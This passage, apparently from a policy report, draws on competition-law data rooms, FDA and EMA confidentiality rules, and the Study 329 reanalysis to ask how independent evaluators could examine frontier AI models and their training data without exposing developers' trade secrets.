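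In the United States, judges issue protective orders that specify who may read confidential material in a lawsuit. The standard order in the FTC's administrative cases lets outside lawyers and experts read this material, but not the companies' employees, including their in-house lawyers. Federal courts give more weight to each person's role. In *U.S. Steel Corp. v. United States* (1984), a federal appeals court held that judges should not exclude lawyers merely because they work in-house, and should ask whether they take part in competitive decisions such as pricing. The FTC's objection to two companies' in-house lawyers in 2024 followed the same reasoning.

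Excluding employees doesn't prevent outside advisers from making mistakes. In 2014 a federal court in California sanctioned Quinn Emanuel, Samsung's law firm in a patent case against Apple, for sending Samsung an expert report without removing all the confidential terms of Apple's licence with Nokia. The firm had to pay more than $2 million towards Apple's and Nokia's legal costs. It had redacted the report itself, whereas in the Commission's data rooms and the CMA's ring an official has to approve the text before the client receives it and may catch such a mistake.

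### UPS v Commission

In January 2013 the Commission blocked UPS from buying TNT Express, a competing delivery company. It concluded that the merger would harm competition in express small-package delivery in 15 European countries, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court confirms the need for transparency and full disclosure*. DHL would have been the only alternative to UPS in those countries, and the Commission predicted that prices would rise.

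The prediction came from a price-concentration model, which uses differences in competition to estimate how prices change when a competitor disappears. In simplified form,

$$p = \alpha + \beta C + \text{other factors}, \qquad \Delta p = \beta\,(C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

where $p$ is the price, $C$ measures how concentrated the market is and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first equation is fitted to past data to find $\beta$, the effect of concentration on price. The second uses $\beta$ to predict the price rise $\Delta p$ from the merger.

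The model UPS saw with the statement of objections used only a continuous variable for concentration, which can take any value in a range. In the final version, the Commission used a discrete variable, which moves in steps, to estimate $\beta$, the effect of losing a competitor. It then used a continuous variable for the change in $C$ to predict the effect of the merger, as PYMNTS's *The European Court of Justice's Judgment In Case C-265/17 P* explains.

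There can be good reasons for such a change, but an economist would want to test it by running both versions on the data. The result might depend on where the steps fall, or an effect measured in steps might not carry over to a smooth scale. UPS's economists couldn't run this test because the Commission never showed them the final model.

The EU General Court annulled the ban in *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2017). The Commission should have sent UPS the final model before adopting its decision, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Economists must respect due process too* (2017). The Commission appealed, arguing that it did not have to notify UPS of the changes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) rejected the appeal and held that merging companies must be able to comment on all the factors on which the Commission intends to base its decision.

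Since 2011, the Commission's best practices had allowed it to provide, on request, the data and code behind its "final economic analysis". The ruling made this closer to an obligation than an option, at least where the model has changed substantially.

The courts annulled the ban because UPS had no chance to challenge the final model, so they did not have to decide whether the model was right. But UPS did not get TNT, because FedEx had bought it in 2016. A right to check a conclusion is much less useful if a court enforces it only years after the decision.

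The case is a useful precedent for AI evaluation because developers also change models after outsiders have examined them. An evaluator might test a checkpoint in March, and the developer might then train the model for another month, replace a safety filter and release it in May. The March results are still evidence about the May model, but their strength depends on what changed, and the developer may be the only one who knows. Evaluators could ask for a list of every change since the version they tested, and for enough access to repeat their most important tests on the final version.

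The legal basis for UPS's victory does not apply as easily to AI evaluation. UPS had a right of defence because the Commission was about to make a decision against it. An evaluator faces no accusation, and the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no comparable right to examine it. A legislator could create such a right, but the UPS case does not.

### How far the data room fits an AI evaluation

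Economists in a data room and evaluators testing a model both run their own code on secret material that they can't take away, to check someone else's conclusions. The Commission's procedure shows that outsiders can analyse confidential data as well as read documents, without keeping the data. A room of this kind might need little alteration for an evaluator who wants to study training data or recalculate a developer's test results.

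Testing the model itself is harder, first because it takes more computing power than the ordinary PCs the Commission supplies can provide. Qwen 72B, one of the public models that Goyal and colleagues tested, needs 144 gigabytes of memory just to hold its weights at two bytes each, and several times as much for retraining. A room for frontier models would therefore have to control access to a data centre, most likely the developer's own.

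An evaluation also takes longer and is less predictable. Economists usually arrive with a specific calculation to check, whereas evaluators often discover what to look for as they go, and one strange result may determine what they test for the rest of the week. The CMA's 14 working days were fewer than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum for testing a model. The repeat visits the tribunal insisted on in the hospitals case are a better guide than the two days it criticised.

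The ban on communication would hinder AI evaluators more than it hinders economists. Evaluators often use other AI models to write test questions and grade the answers, and they consult specialists when a model says something alarming about, for example, a virus. Inside a sealed room, they would need those models installed on the local machines and the specialists admitted to the team. Both are possible, but they would have to be arranged before the evaluation began, when the evaluators may not yet know which specialists they need.

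In an AI evaluation, the rules on bringing in code would expose the evaluator's secrets. Commission officials may inspect advisers' papers at any time, and the machines keep a log of the work and every file the advisers create. If a developer ran the room on the same terms, it would have a full record of the evaluator's tests. A room for AI evaluation would instead need logs that an investigator could open after a suspected breach but that the developer could not read during normal work.

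Existing penalties would also be somewhat weaker against evaluators, since most hold no professional licence and a contract alone cannot make a leak a crime. Exclusion from future evaluations would still be a serious punishment for an organisation that does little else, but someone other than the developer would need to decide whether it broke the rules. Otherwise a developer could exclude an evaluator because it disliked the findings.

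### Who could be the neutral host

The Commission gains nothing if the accused company and its competitors learn each other's prices, but it is not neutral about the analysis that the company's economists come to check, because it produced that analysis. The economists work in the Commission's building, on its computers, and need its approval for their report. They can accept this partly because the Hearing Officer can overrule DG Competition on access and the EU courts can annul the final decision.

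If an AI developer ran the data room, it would also be the data provider. It would own the secrets, have an interest in the conclusion being tested, watch the evaluators work and censor their report. No Hearing Officer would oversee it unless a contract or law created that role.

A government body seems the most natural replacement. It could have legal duties of secrecy like the CMA's, and it doesn't sell a competing model. But developers might reasonably hesitate to give any government a copy of their weights, particularly a foreign government or one that also wants to use the model for its armed forces. Cloud companies have the computers and security staff, but the largest ones also train frontier models or own shares in companies that do. A non-profit could be independent of governments and cloud companies, but it would have to protect a very attractive target for theft on a much smaller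 budget.

These objections are strongest if the host has to hold the weights, but it may not have to. The Commission does several jobs that an AI arrangement could separate. The developer could keep the weights on its own machines, while an outside host controlled the evaluators' workspace, kept the logs and checked reports for trade secrets, and a separate referee handled disputes. In Brussels, data providers' lawyers may enter the data room at any time, solely to verify that the safeguards are adequate. The same right would let the developer check that its secrets were secure without reading the tests.

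The evaluators would then depend on the developer to load the right model, a problem the Commission's visitors also faced in UPS's case. The host would need technical staff who could confirm which version was running and recognise a training secret in a report. It would also need some power over the developer. DG Competition can open a data room because it has already used its legal powers to obtain the data. A host without such powers could supervise only the access that a developer agreed to give.

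## How drug regulators examine secret files

Any company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first give its trial data and manufacturing secrets to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA staff study the file for months and can ask for more information. If the answers don't satisfy them, they can keep the product off the market.

### From clinical trial to decision

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes drug regulation as approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Drug companies test a molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials look at safety and effectiveness in patients. A company must register an experimental drug with the FDA before testing it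 on people in the United States, so the agency knows about those trials while they are still running. AI evaluators have no comparable register and often see only the tests that a developer chooses to report.

After the trials, the company submits a new drug application. It contains results for individual patients as well as averages, and describes the ingredients, the production process and the checks on each batch. The FDA's doctors, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists each review their part and write their own assessment. For a new active ingredient, the agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months if the drug gets priority.

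With patient-level data, the FDA's statisticians can repeat the company's analysis and try others. Suppose a company gives a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. It reports that 75% improved on the drug and 60% on the placebo, but it has counted only the patients who finished the course, 80 on the drug and 95 on the placebo. Of those, 60 improved on the drug and 57 on the placebo. If the statisticians count everyone who dropped out as a failure, the benefit shrinks from 15 percentage points to three. They couldn't discover this from the two reported percentages alone. In AI evaluation, test transcripts similarly let evaluators repeat a developer's analysis and try others.

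The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, has traditionally worked with less data than the FDA. Its assessors, who come from national agencies, have relied mainly on companies' study reports and asked for patient-level data when they needed it. In 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies submitted that data routinely. European regulators used to accept summaries of experiments where the FDA wanted full results, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe later moved towards the American approach. The EMA has also published many companies' trial reports, which outside researchers can check.

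The FDA also inspects some of the clinics where trials took place, because reanalysis can't show that a doctor invented the patients. Inspectors compare medical charts, laboratory reports and consent forms with the data in the application. Other inspectors visit the factory to check that it can make the drug as described and that its original laboratory records match the submitted figures. It is an offence to refuse inspectors entry.

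In one such inspection, in 2002, FDA inspectors visited an Alabama clinic that had tested the antibiotic Ketek. The clinic had enrolled about 400 patients, the most of any site in a safety study of more than 24,000 run by the manufacturer, Aventis. The doctor in charge of the clinic later pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004 but did not rely on the study. Inspectors with the legal power to demand an AI developer's original test logs could similarly compare them with the results it reported.

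### Why companies trust the FDA with secrets

Companies submit their files because they can't sell the drug otherwise, but it also helps that an official who leaks a trade secret can go to prison. The FDA lists two criminal statutes among the rules that bind its staff. The first, 21 U.S.C. 331(j), covers trade secrets about a "method or process" that the agency obtained under its regulatory powers. It forbids anyone to use such a secret for their own advantage or to reveal it outside the health department and the courts. The second, 18 U.S.C. 1905, covers a wider range of business information. Both carry up to a year in prison for a first offence, and an official convicted under the second also loses their job.

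The FDA's regulations define a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used to make a product, and exempt it from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Other commercial information, such as unpublished sales figures, gets separate protection. Under the edition of the application rules published by GPO (2013), the FDA generally doesn't disclose that an application exists until the agency approves the drug or the company has made the application public.

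A similar definition would suit AI fairly well. It would cover a training method, which is a process for making a product, but not the discovery that a safety filter fails. A law could therefore protect the method strictly and still let a regulator publish the failure, perhaps after giving the developer time to fix it.

The criminal statutes protect know-how less well. Neither stops an FDA reviewer from reading a company's file and then taking a job with a competitor. Using the secret there would be a crime, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an idea came from the file. An AI regulator would probably also need a cooling-off period before reviewers could join a competitor of a company whose files they had read.

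A provision in GovInfo's *Confidential information* also lets the FDA share confidential information with contractors who need it for their work, but the FDA must require them to take security precautions. An AI regulator with the same power could obtain a developer's records by law and hire independent evaluators to examine them without the developer's consent. It would not need to employ every specialist permanently.

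### Drug master files

Drug companies often buy ingredients from suppliers that refuse to reveal how they make them. The FDA needs to know, but the customer doesn't. A supplier can therefore send the information directly to the agency in a drug master file, under a regulation numbered 21 CFR 314.420. Johnson (2026), an FDA supervisor, describes the file as a confidential submission that no law requires and that the agency cannot open without the owner's authorisation. It works as follows:

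1. The supplier sends the FDA details of its process, quality controls and facilities. The agency neither approves the file nor normally reviews it at this stage.
2. When a customer wants to use the ingredient in a drug, the supplier writes a letter of authorization. FDA's *Guideline for Drug Master Files* defines this as written permission for the agency to refer to the file in support of someone else's submission. The customer gets a copy of the letter but not the file.
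3. The customer puts the letter in its own application. The supplier can restrict its permission to particular drugs, and must then list them, as FindLaw's *Drug master files* shows.
4. FDA staff read the file as part of their review of the customer's drug. If they find a problem, they explain it to the supplier and tell the customer only that the file is deficient.
5. If the supplier changes anything in the file, it must notify every customer with permission to refer to it.

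Other master files cover packaging, colourings and flavourings, according to the FDA. One file can support applications from many customers, so the supplier doesn't have to negotiate a separate disclosure with each.

AI developers are in a similar position when other companies build on their models. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that uses a frontier model to summarise patients' records. A health regulator may want to know what medical text the developer trained the model on and how often the model invents a diagnosis in testing. The company can't answer, and the developer doesn't want to tell a customer that may also buy from its rivals. The developer could file the answers with the regulator and authorise it to use them when it reviews the program. The FDA already accepts master files for medical devices, so developers could try this in one field without a new law.

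The duty to report changes would be especially useful for AI, because companies that build on a model may not know what the developer has changed, just as UPS never saw the Commission's final model. A chemical supplier changes its process only occasionally, but a developer might adjust a model or its filters every week. A workable rule would therefore have to specify which changes must be reported, such as any retraining or any weakening of a filter.

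Sometimes the customer also needs to know what is in the file. A model that is safe in the developer's own chatbot may be dangerous in a program that lets it prescribe drugs, and the company building that program can't guard against weaknesses it doesn't know about. European regulators have a partial solution for the active ingredients in medicines, in which the supplier divides its file into two parts. The open part gives the customer the information it needs to take responsibility for the medicine, and only regulators see the closed part. An AI developer could put known failures and safe limits of use in the open part, and training methods and data sources in the closed part.

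A master file would still cover only part of what evaluators want. It contains documents, so a regulator could read about the model but not test it. A developer that sells its own chatbot to the public would also face no customer pressure to create one. Suppliers create master files because their customers need them to get a drug approved.

### Advisory committees and foreign regulators

For difficult decisions, the FDA consults advisory committees of outside doctors, scientists and statisticians, usually with a consumer representative. Voting members become temporary government employees, so the criminal law on trade secrets applies to them. They must also declare investments, grants and consulting work involving the drug's manufacturer or its competitors. The FDA can exclude a member with a conflict of interest or, if it needs their expertise enough, grant a waiver and publish it. This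 approach is more flexible than an automatic bar and would suit a field as small as AI evaluation.

Most committee meetings are public. The FDA publishes briefing documents with the trade secrets removed, and can close part of a meeting if members need to discuss them. Members don't normally read the whole application, so they depend on the agency's account of it. In January 2003 the FDA presented the Ketek safety study to a committee without mentioning the problems its inspectors had found, and the committee voted for approval. The FDA was conducting a criminal investigation at the time, which may justify not telling the public, but doesn't justify letting the experts rely on suspect data. Outside experts reviewing an AI model would need the right to ask for original records, even if they seldom used it.

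The committees' votes are not binding. In 2020 none of the eleven voting members of one committee accepted the only positive trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that the drug worked, but the FDA approved it the next year. Because the vote was public, the agency had to defend its decision, and three members resigned in protest.

Section 331(j) does not allow trade secrets to be shared with foreign regulators, so Congress passed a separate provision for them in 2012. Under the text on GovInfo, the US government must first certify that the other government has the legal authority and proven ability to protect trade secrets. The other government must also promise in writing to keep them confidential unless the company permits disclosure or the United States declares a public health emergency. Since 2017, the FDA has been able to send complete inspection reports, including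 trade secrets, to the European Commission and the EMA. The law limits other sharing mainly to investigations of drugs that may cause serious harm.

Frontier models are sold worldwide, and a developer would probably prefer one thorough examination to a dozen governments asking for the same records. Certification could reassure the developer that even the least secure recipient would not expose its secrets. It would be harder to stop a government from using what it learned to help its own AI companies or armed forces. The American law allows shared inspection reports to be used only for civil regulation, but the United States would have trouble checking whether another country obeyed.

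### What companies left out of their announcements

When the FDA refuses a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter, which explains what was wrong and often how to fix it. For decades the agency normally kept these letters secret while the drug remained unapproved, and companies decided what to tell the public. The EMA was already required to publish its reasons for a refusal (Clinical Informatics News, *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA*, 2015).

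FDA staff could measure the effect of this secrecy because they had the letters. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie and colleagues (2015) examined all 61 applications that first received a refusal letter from the agency's main drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. They split each letter and any matching press release into separate statements and checked which of the FDA's statements the company had disclosed.

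| What the letters contained | What the companies announced |
|---|---|
| 61 refusals | No press release for 11; a press release that matched nothing in the letter for 13 |
| 687 statements in total | 93 (14%) |
| 191 statements about effectiveness | 30 (16%) |
| 150 statements about safety | 22 (15%) |
| 32 requests for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 19 (59%) |
| 7 reports of higher death rates among treated patients | 1 |

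In 24 of the 61 cases, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from the company. Some omissions were probably harmless, since a letter can contain many minor points and a press release is short, but that doesn't excuse leaving out a higher death rate. Companies disclosed even less when the FDA found an application too deficient to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that applicants had announced only 16 of 103 refuse-to-file letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

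AI developers have the same incentive when they summarise an outside evaluation in their own publications. An evaluator who must let the developer announce the results should expect it to omit serious findings, even if every sentence it publishes is true.

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters refusing drugs that it had since approved, with trade secrets removed. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) found that the vast majority were already public. The FDA made a larger change that September, when it published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. Some letters contradicted what companies had told investors. PharmaVoice gives the example of Corcept Therapeutics and its drug for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder.

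In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and the agency stopped releasing complete response letters. The firm argued that publication "contravenes decades of agency practice" (PharmExec, 2026). Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, said that publication also broke the FDA's own regulations. The agency published 14 more letters in July (Fierce Biotech). In October it renewed its commitment to openness about its decisions in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). By 12 November it seemed to have stopped releasing letters again, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

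Staffing is part of the difficulty. *An Incomplete Response*, by Josh Morrison in Life Science Leader, quotes the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb as saying he decided against publishing the letters because redacting them would take too many staff. The petition asked for notice before publication so that companies could contest the redactions. That request is fair if the deadline is short and someone other than the company makes the final decision. A law on AI evaluation could settle both points in advance.

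### The debate over an FDA for AI

The American government once did more drug testing itself. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that federal chemists analysed Clark Stanley's snake oil in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil. Today companies run the trials and the FDA checks them. This saves the government money but gives companies a large say in what the evidence contains.

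Carpenter and Ezell explain why the system nevertheless produces a lot of evidence. The regulator usually wants more proof than the company itself would need, so the company keeps testing. Drug companies also make most of their profit from newer products, which gives them reason to stay on good terms with an agency that will judge the next one. AI developers depend on new models in much the same way, so a regulator that could refuse a release would have considerable influence over them.

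Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the rest of the system would transfer as easily. A molecule stays the same after approval, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Drug regulators also know most of the harms they are looking for, such as liver damage, and can estimate their frequency. If a drug harms a share $r$ of patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among $n$ patients is

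$$P = 1-(1-r)^n$$

A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 3,000. The calculation works because trial patients resemble later ones and doctors recognise harms such as liver damage. A million harmless replies from an AI model are less reassuring, because an attacker keeps trying prompts until one works rather than choosing them at random. Evaluators may also fail to imagine the harm that matters. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

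The timing of approval is another difficulty. A drug that fails its trials does no harm if it stays in storage, but an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run as well as before release. A regulator might detect such a run from the computing power it uses, but could do little about one in another country.

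Drug companies don't always do the tests they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. An AI regulator that allowed a model's release on condition of later testing would need to check that the testing was done, and preferably be able to withdraw permission if it wasn't.

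The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues for requiring approval before sale, even though the evidence is poor. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. Withholding approval also gives companies a stronger motive to obey than fines do, since large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of business. Carpenter and Ezell's own history supports part of this argument, because the FDA's standards and the science of clinical trials developed together over decades. But a regulator can require tests only for dangers that someone has thought of, and the worst AI risks may not leave decades to learn.

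Opponents are more worried about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large companies can survive a long review more easily than start-ups and universities. The FDA's ten-month target would be too slow for models that developers replace every few months. A faster review would need more experts, and the FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with developers that pay far more.

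In practice, the choice may be between formal and informal approval. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary evaluation process for frontier models, then used export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI but considers this arrangement worse in some respects, because nobody published the standards, the evidence or a way to appeal. Fable returned with new safeguards after private negotiations. A secret review can protect a developer's methods, but if the reasons for the decision are also secret, other developers can't learn from it and outsiders can't tell a safety problem from a political dispute.

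A government could adopt much of the FDA's approach to secrets without giving a regulator power over model releases. Master files, contractor access and criminal penalties for leaks would all be useful to an agency that only inspected and reported. Drug regulation in the United States began this way, with a 1906 law that let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale but did not require approval in advance.

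## Independent reanalysis of clinical trial data

FDA staff can recalculate a drug company's results from its patient records, but most doctors learn about a trial from a short medical journal article that the company may have paid for and helped to write. Over the past decade or so, researchers who work for neither companies nor regulators have gained access to more of the evidence behind these articles. Regulators publish some of it after redaction, and researchers can analyse the rest on remote systems if a company or a review panel approves their request.

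Evidence from a clinical trial is available at three levels of detail. A case report form is the full record of one patient, often hundreds of pages long. The clinical study report is the company's account of the trial, including tables and the protocol, which is the plan written before the trial began. The journal article summarises that report in a few pages.

### Publication after redaction

The EMA publishes clinical study reports under its Policy 0070, adopted in 2014. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025) explains the procedure for a new medicine:

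1. The EMA sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to agree or to explain, with page numbers, what it thinks should come off the list.
2. The company proposes redactions and justifies each passage it wants to withhold as commercially confidential. It must do this within 30 days of the EMA's scientific opinion on the medicine.
3. The EMA reviews the proposals and tells the company which ones it rejects.
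4. The company submits the final version and declares that these are the same reports the EMA assessed. Publication follows within 120 days of the opinion.

The declaration makes it harder for a company to prepare a more flattering version for the public. Anyone who registers with the EMA can read the reports on screen or download and print them, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*. Citeline's *Making sense of clinical trial data disclosure in the EU* describes two sets of terms of use, depending on what the reader wants the data for.

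The EMA has struggled to keep publishing clinical data. It suspended Policy 0070 in 2018 because of its move to Amsterdam, kept it suspended during the pandemic except for COVID-19 medicines, and relaunched it in September 2023, according to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*. In May 2025 it extended publication to all new medicines and major new uses of existing ones, but not to generics or other copies. A backlog remained from the years of suspension. EMA staff considered working through it in order, but thought publishing old reports on request would better suit the agency's resources.

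Health Canada has published similar documents since 2019, once it has decided on an application, and includes medical devices as well as drugs.

Drug companies challenged the EMA's openness in court, and in January 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against two of them. PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep secret the whole study report on its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. MSD Animal Health wanted the same for toxicology reports on a flea and tick treatment. Both argued that the EMA should presume such reports to be entirely confidential. The court held that the EMA did not have to, and that a company must identify the sensitive passages and explain how releasing them would actually harm it.

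Both cases arose from requests under the EU's general law on access to documents, which applies only to documents a public body already holds and so doesn't cover most of an AI developer's files. But the court's test would work well in a contract or a new law on AI evaluation, since a developer that had to justify each redaction would find it harder to withhold a whole report just because a few pages contain a training secret.

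### Requests for patient records

Patient records contain too much personal detail for a regulator to publish after light editing, so companies share them through request systems. The British drug company GlaxoSmithKline opened ClinicalStudyDataRequest in 2013, and other companies later joined. The YODA Project at Yale University decides on requests for data from Johnson & Johnson's trials. Vivli, a non-profit platform that opened in 2018, hosts trial data from many companies and universities.

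A researcher typically submits a research question, an analysis plan and a declaration of interests. After approval, the researcher's institution signs an agreement on how it will use the data, and the researcher gets a remote workspace with statistical software and records stripped of names. Some data owners let researchers download the records, while others let only results leave the workspace.

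Researchers were slow to request shared trial data. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2016 that researchers had requested data from only about 15% of the more than 3,000 trials on three platforms, mostly to ask new questions rather than to check the original findings. The best-known reanalysis is that of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil in the United States.

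### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, which merged into GSK in 2000, funded the trial. From 1994, doctors at 12 North American centres gave 275 adolescents with major depression either paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues reported in a child psychiatry journal that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

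An FDA reviewer called it a failed trial the next year, because neither drug had clearly beaten the placebo. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that more than two million paroxetine prescriptions were written for US children and adolescents that same year, after a marketing campaign that praised the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". New York State sued GSK in 2004, and the settlement required the company to publish its clinical study report. In 2012 GSK paid $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, some of which concerned its promotion of paroxetine for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

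In June 2013, researchers from the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials initiative asked GSK whether it would correct the published account of Study 329. GSK defended the article, so a team of outsiders set out to rewrite it. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team got the data. They already had the public study report. GSK took five weeks to approve their analysis plan, then gave them access to patient-level data through a remote desktop. They had to negotiate separately for the case report forms, about 77,000 pages with the patients' names removed.

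The company whose conclusions were in doubt controlled access to the evidence and approved the plan for checking it. In this case it agreed to a request from some of its fiercest critics, but by then it had already reached a criminal settlement and the study report was public.

### Looking through the periscope

Jureidini and Nardo (2014), in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, complained about the remote desktop while the reanalysis was still under way. The team, which called it "the periscope", had to work in a single window that ran only software GSK had installed and repeatedly asked for passwords.

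The case report forms were the worst part, because reviewers could see only one page at a time and couldn't print, write in the margins or sort the reports of side effects. They also couldn't reduce bias by having several people code packets of forms independently. In effect, one person read the forms and a second helped with unclear cases. They spent about a thousand hours on the forms of 93 of the 275 patients (34%). If those forms were of average length, they read about 26 pages an hour, and reading the forms of all 275 patients would have taken nearly 3,000 hours. The forms they checked were also missing at least a thousand pages.

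Le Noury and colleagues chose to check the records of 85 patients who had left the trial and eight more who they knew had become suicidal. This was sensible given their limited time, because those patients were the most likely to have suffered harm. But it means nobody outside the company knows how accurate the records of the other 182 patients are.

### What the reanalysis changed

The protocol named two main measures of success: the fall in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, and the share of patients who improved by a set amount. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The gap of 1.6 points is well below the four that the protocol treated as meaningful, and differences this large between the three groups would occur about 20% of the time if the drugs did nothing. The share who improved was 67% on paroxetine and 55% on placebo,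 a difference that chance could also explain.

These numbers matched the company's own report. The 2001 article's favourable findings came from four other measures, none of them in the protocol. Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Study 329*, count 19 measures that joined the original eight at various times. If a drug has no effect, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one among $m$ independent tests is

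$$P = 1 - 0.95^{m}$$

For 27 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 75%. The true figure was lower because measures of depression overlap, but some positive results were to be expected from a drug that didn't work.

The reanalysis changed the picture of harm even more.

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events in the 2001 article | 265 | 207 |
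| Adverse events in the company's report | 338 | 277 |
| Adverse events in the reanalysis | 481 | 330 |
| of which psychiatric | 103 | 24 |
| Suicidal or self-injuring patients in the 2001 article | 5 | 1 |
| The same in the company's report | 7 | 1 |
| The same in the reanalysis | 11 | 2 |

The totals also rose for the placebo, so they are weaker evidence than the psychiatric events. Keller and colleagues had combined those events with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group and hid the difference. They had also left out any event that affected fewer than 5% of patients, so a problem affecting 10% could disappear if the company's staff recorded it as agitation in some patients, anxiety in others and nervousness in the rest. The company's coders had filed suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability".

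It matters for AI evaluation how much of this came from the restricted remote access. The 481 adverse events and the eleven suicidal patients in the table came from the public study report, although *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* credits the case report forms with letting the team recategorise events. The forms added 23 events on paroxetine that staff had failed to copy into the report. They also helped to show why patients had left the trial. The company's list for the main phase contained one overdose on paroxetine but no withdrawals for suicidality, and Le Noury and colleagues found five. Those are serious additions, but a reader with only the downloadable report could have overturned most of the 2001 article.

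### The original authors' reply

Nine of the original authors replied in a letter, which Healy printed on his blog with a response (*Study 329*, 2015). They wrote that the academics, not the company, had added the extra measures before anyone knew which patients were on which drug. Specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale worked well for young people.

That would be a respectable reason if the timing could be shown, but neither GSK nor the authors ever produced the analysis plan that was supposed to record it. Jureidini and colleagues also point out that two of the added measures used the Hamilton scale, while none of the dropped secondary measures did.

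The trial investigators had a better case on side effects. The reanalysis used a coding dictionary that did not exist when they ran the trial, and they thought it unsurprising that someone could do better 15 years later. This may excuse some of the difference in totals, but not the coding of suicidal thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability", because the doctors who saw the patients had recorded them in plain words.

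They also objected that the reanalysis applied strict statistics to the drug's benefits and none to its harms. Le Noury and colleagues had already explained that they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests in a trial that wasn't designed to measure harm. The objection is fair, but testing the harms gives the objectors little support. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, a split at least as uneven as the 2001 article's five to one would occur by chance about 21% of the time if paroxetine had no effect on suicidal behaviour, and one at least as uneven as eleven to two about 2% of the time. The eleven-to-two count, however, depends on judgements about a few doubtful cases.

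The reanalysts were not neutral either. Healy had been an expert witness against GSK, and Jureidini had done paid work for a law firm suing it. They answered suspicions of bias by posting their data and a 61-page record of every step. The nine authors wrote that no reanalysis could claim to have definitively got it right. Healy agreed, and said this was why other people need the data too. There was a similar dispute over STAR*D, a large American study of antidepressants. Reanalysts put the share of patients who recovered at 35% instead of the published 67%, and the original investigators rejected this in *The STAR*D Data Remain Strong*.

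Gaining access to the trial data did not get the 2001 article corrected. The journal did not attach a notice of concern until 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and that the journal's own review was still unfinished.

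### Training data

Study 329 is some evidence that evaluators can check a developer's account of its training data without taking a copy away. The reanalysts had no copies of the case report forms, yet they found adverse events that the company had missed. But they knew what to look for because they had the protocol and the study report. An evaluator would need similar documents, such as the developer's rules for filtering hazardous material, dated before the developer applied them, and the developer's account of the results.

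A slow viewing system would hinder an evaluation of AI training data much more than it hindered the reanalysis of a 275-person trial. An evaluator who read one-page training documents at the periscope's 26 pages an hour, eight hours a day, would get through 4,160 of them in the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum. If one document in 100,000 contained instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, a random sample of that size would have about a 4% chance of including any, even though a training set of a billion documents would contain 10,000.

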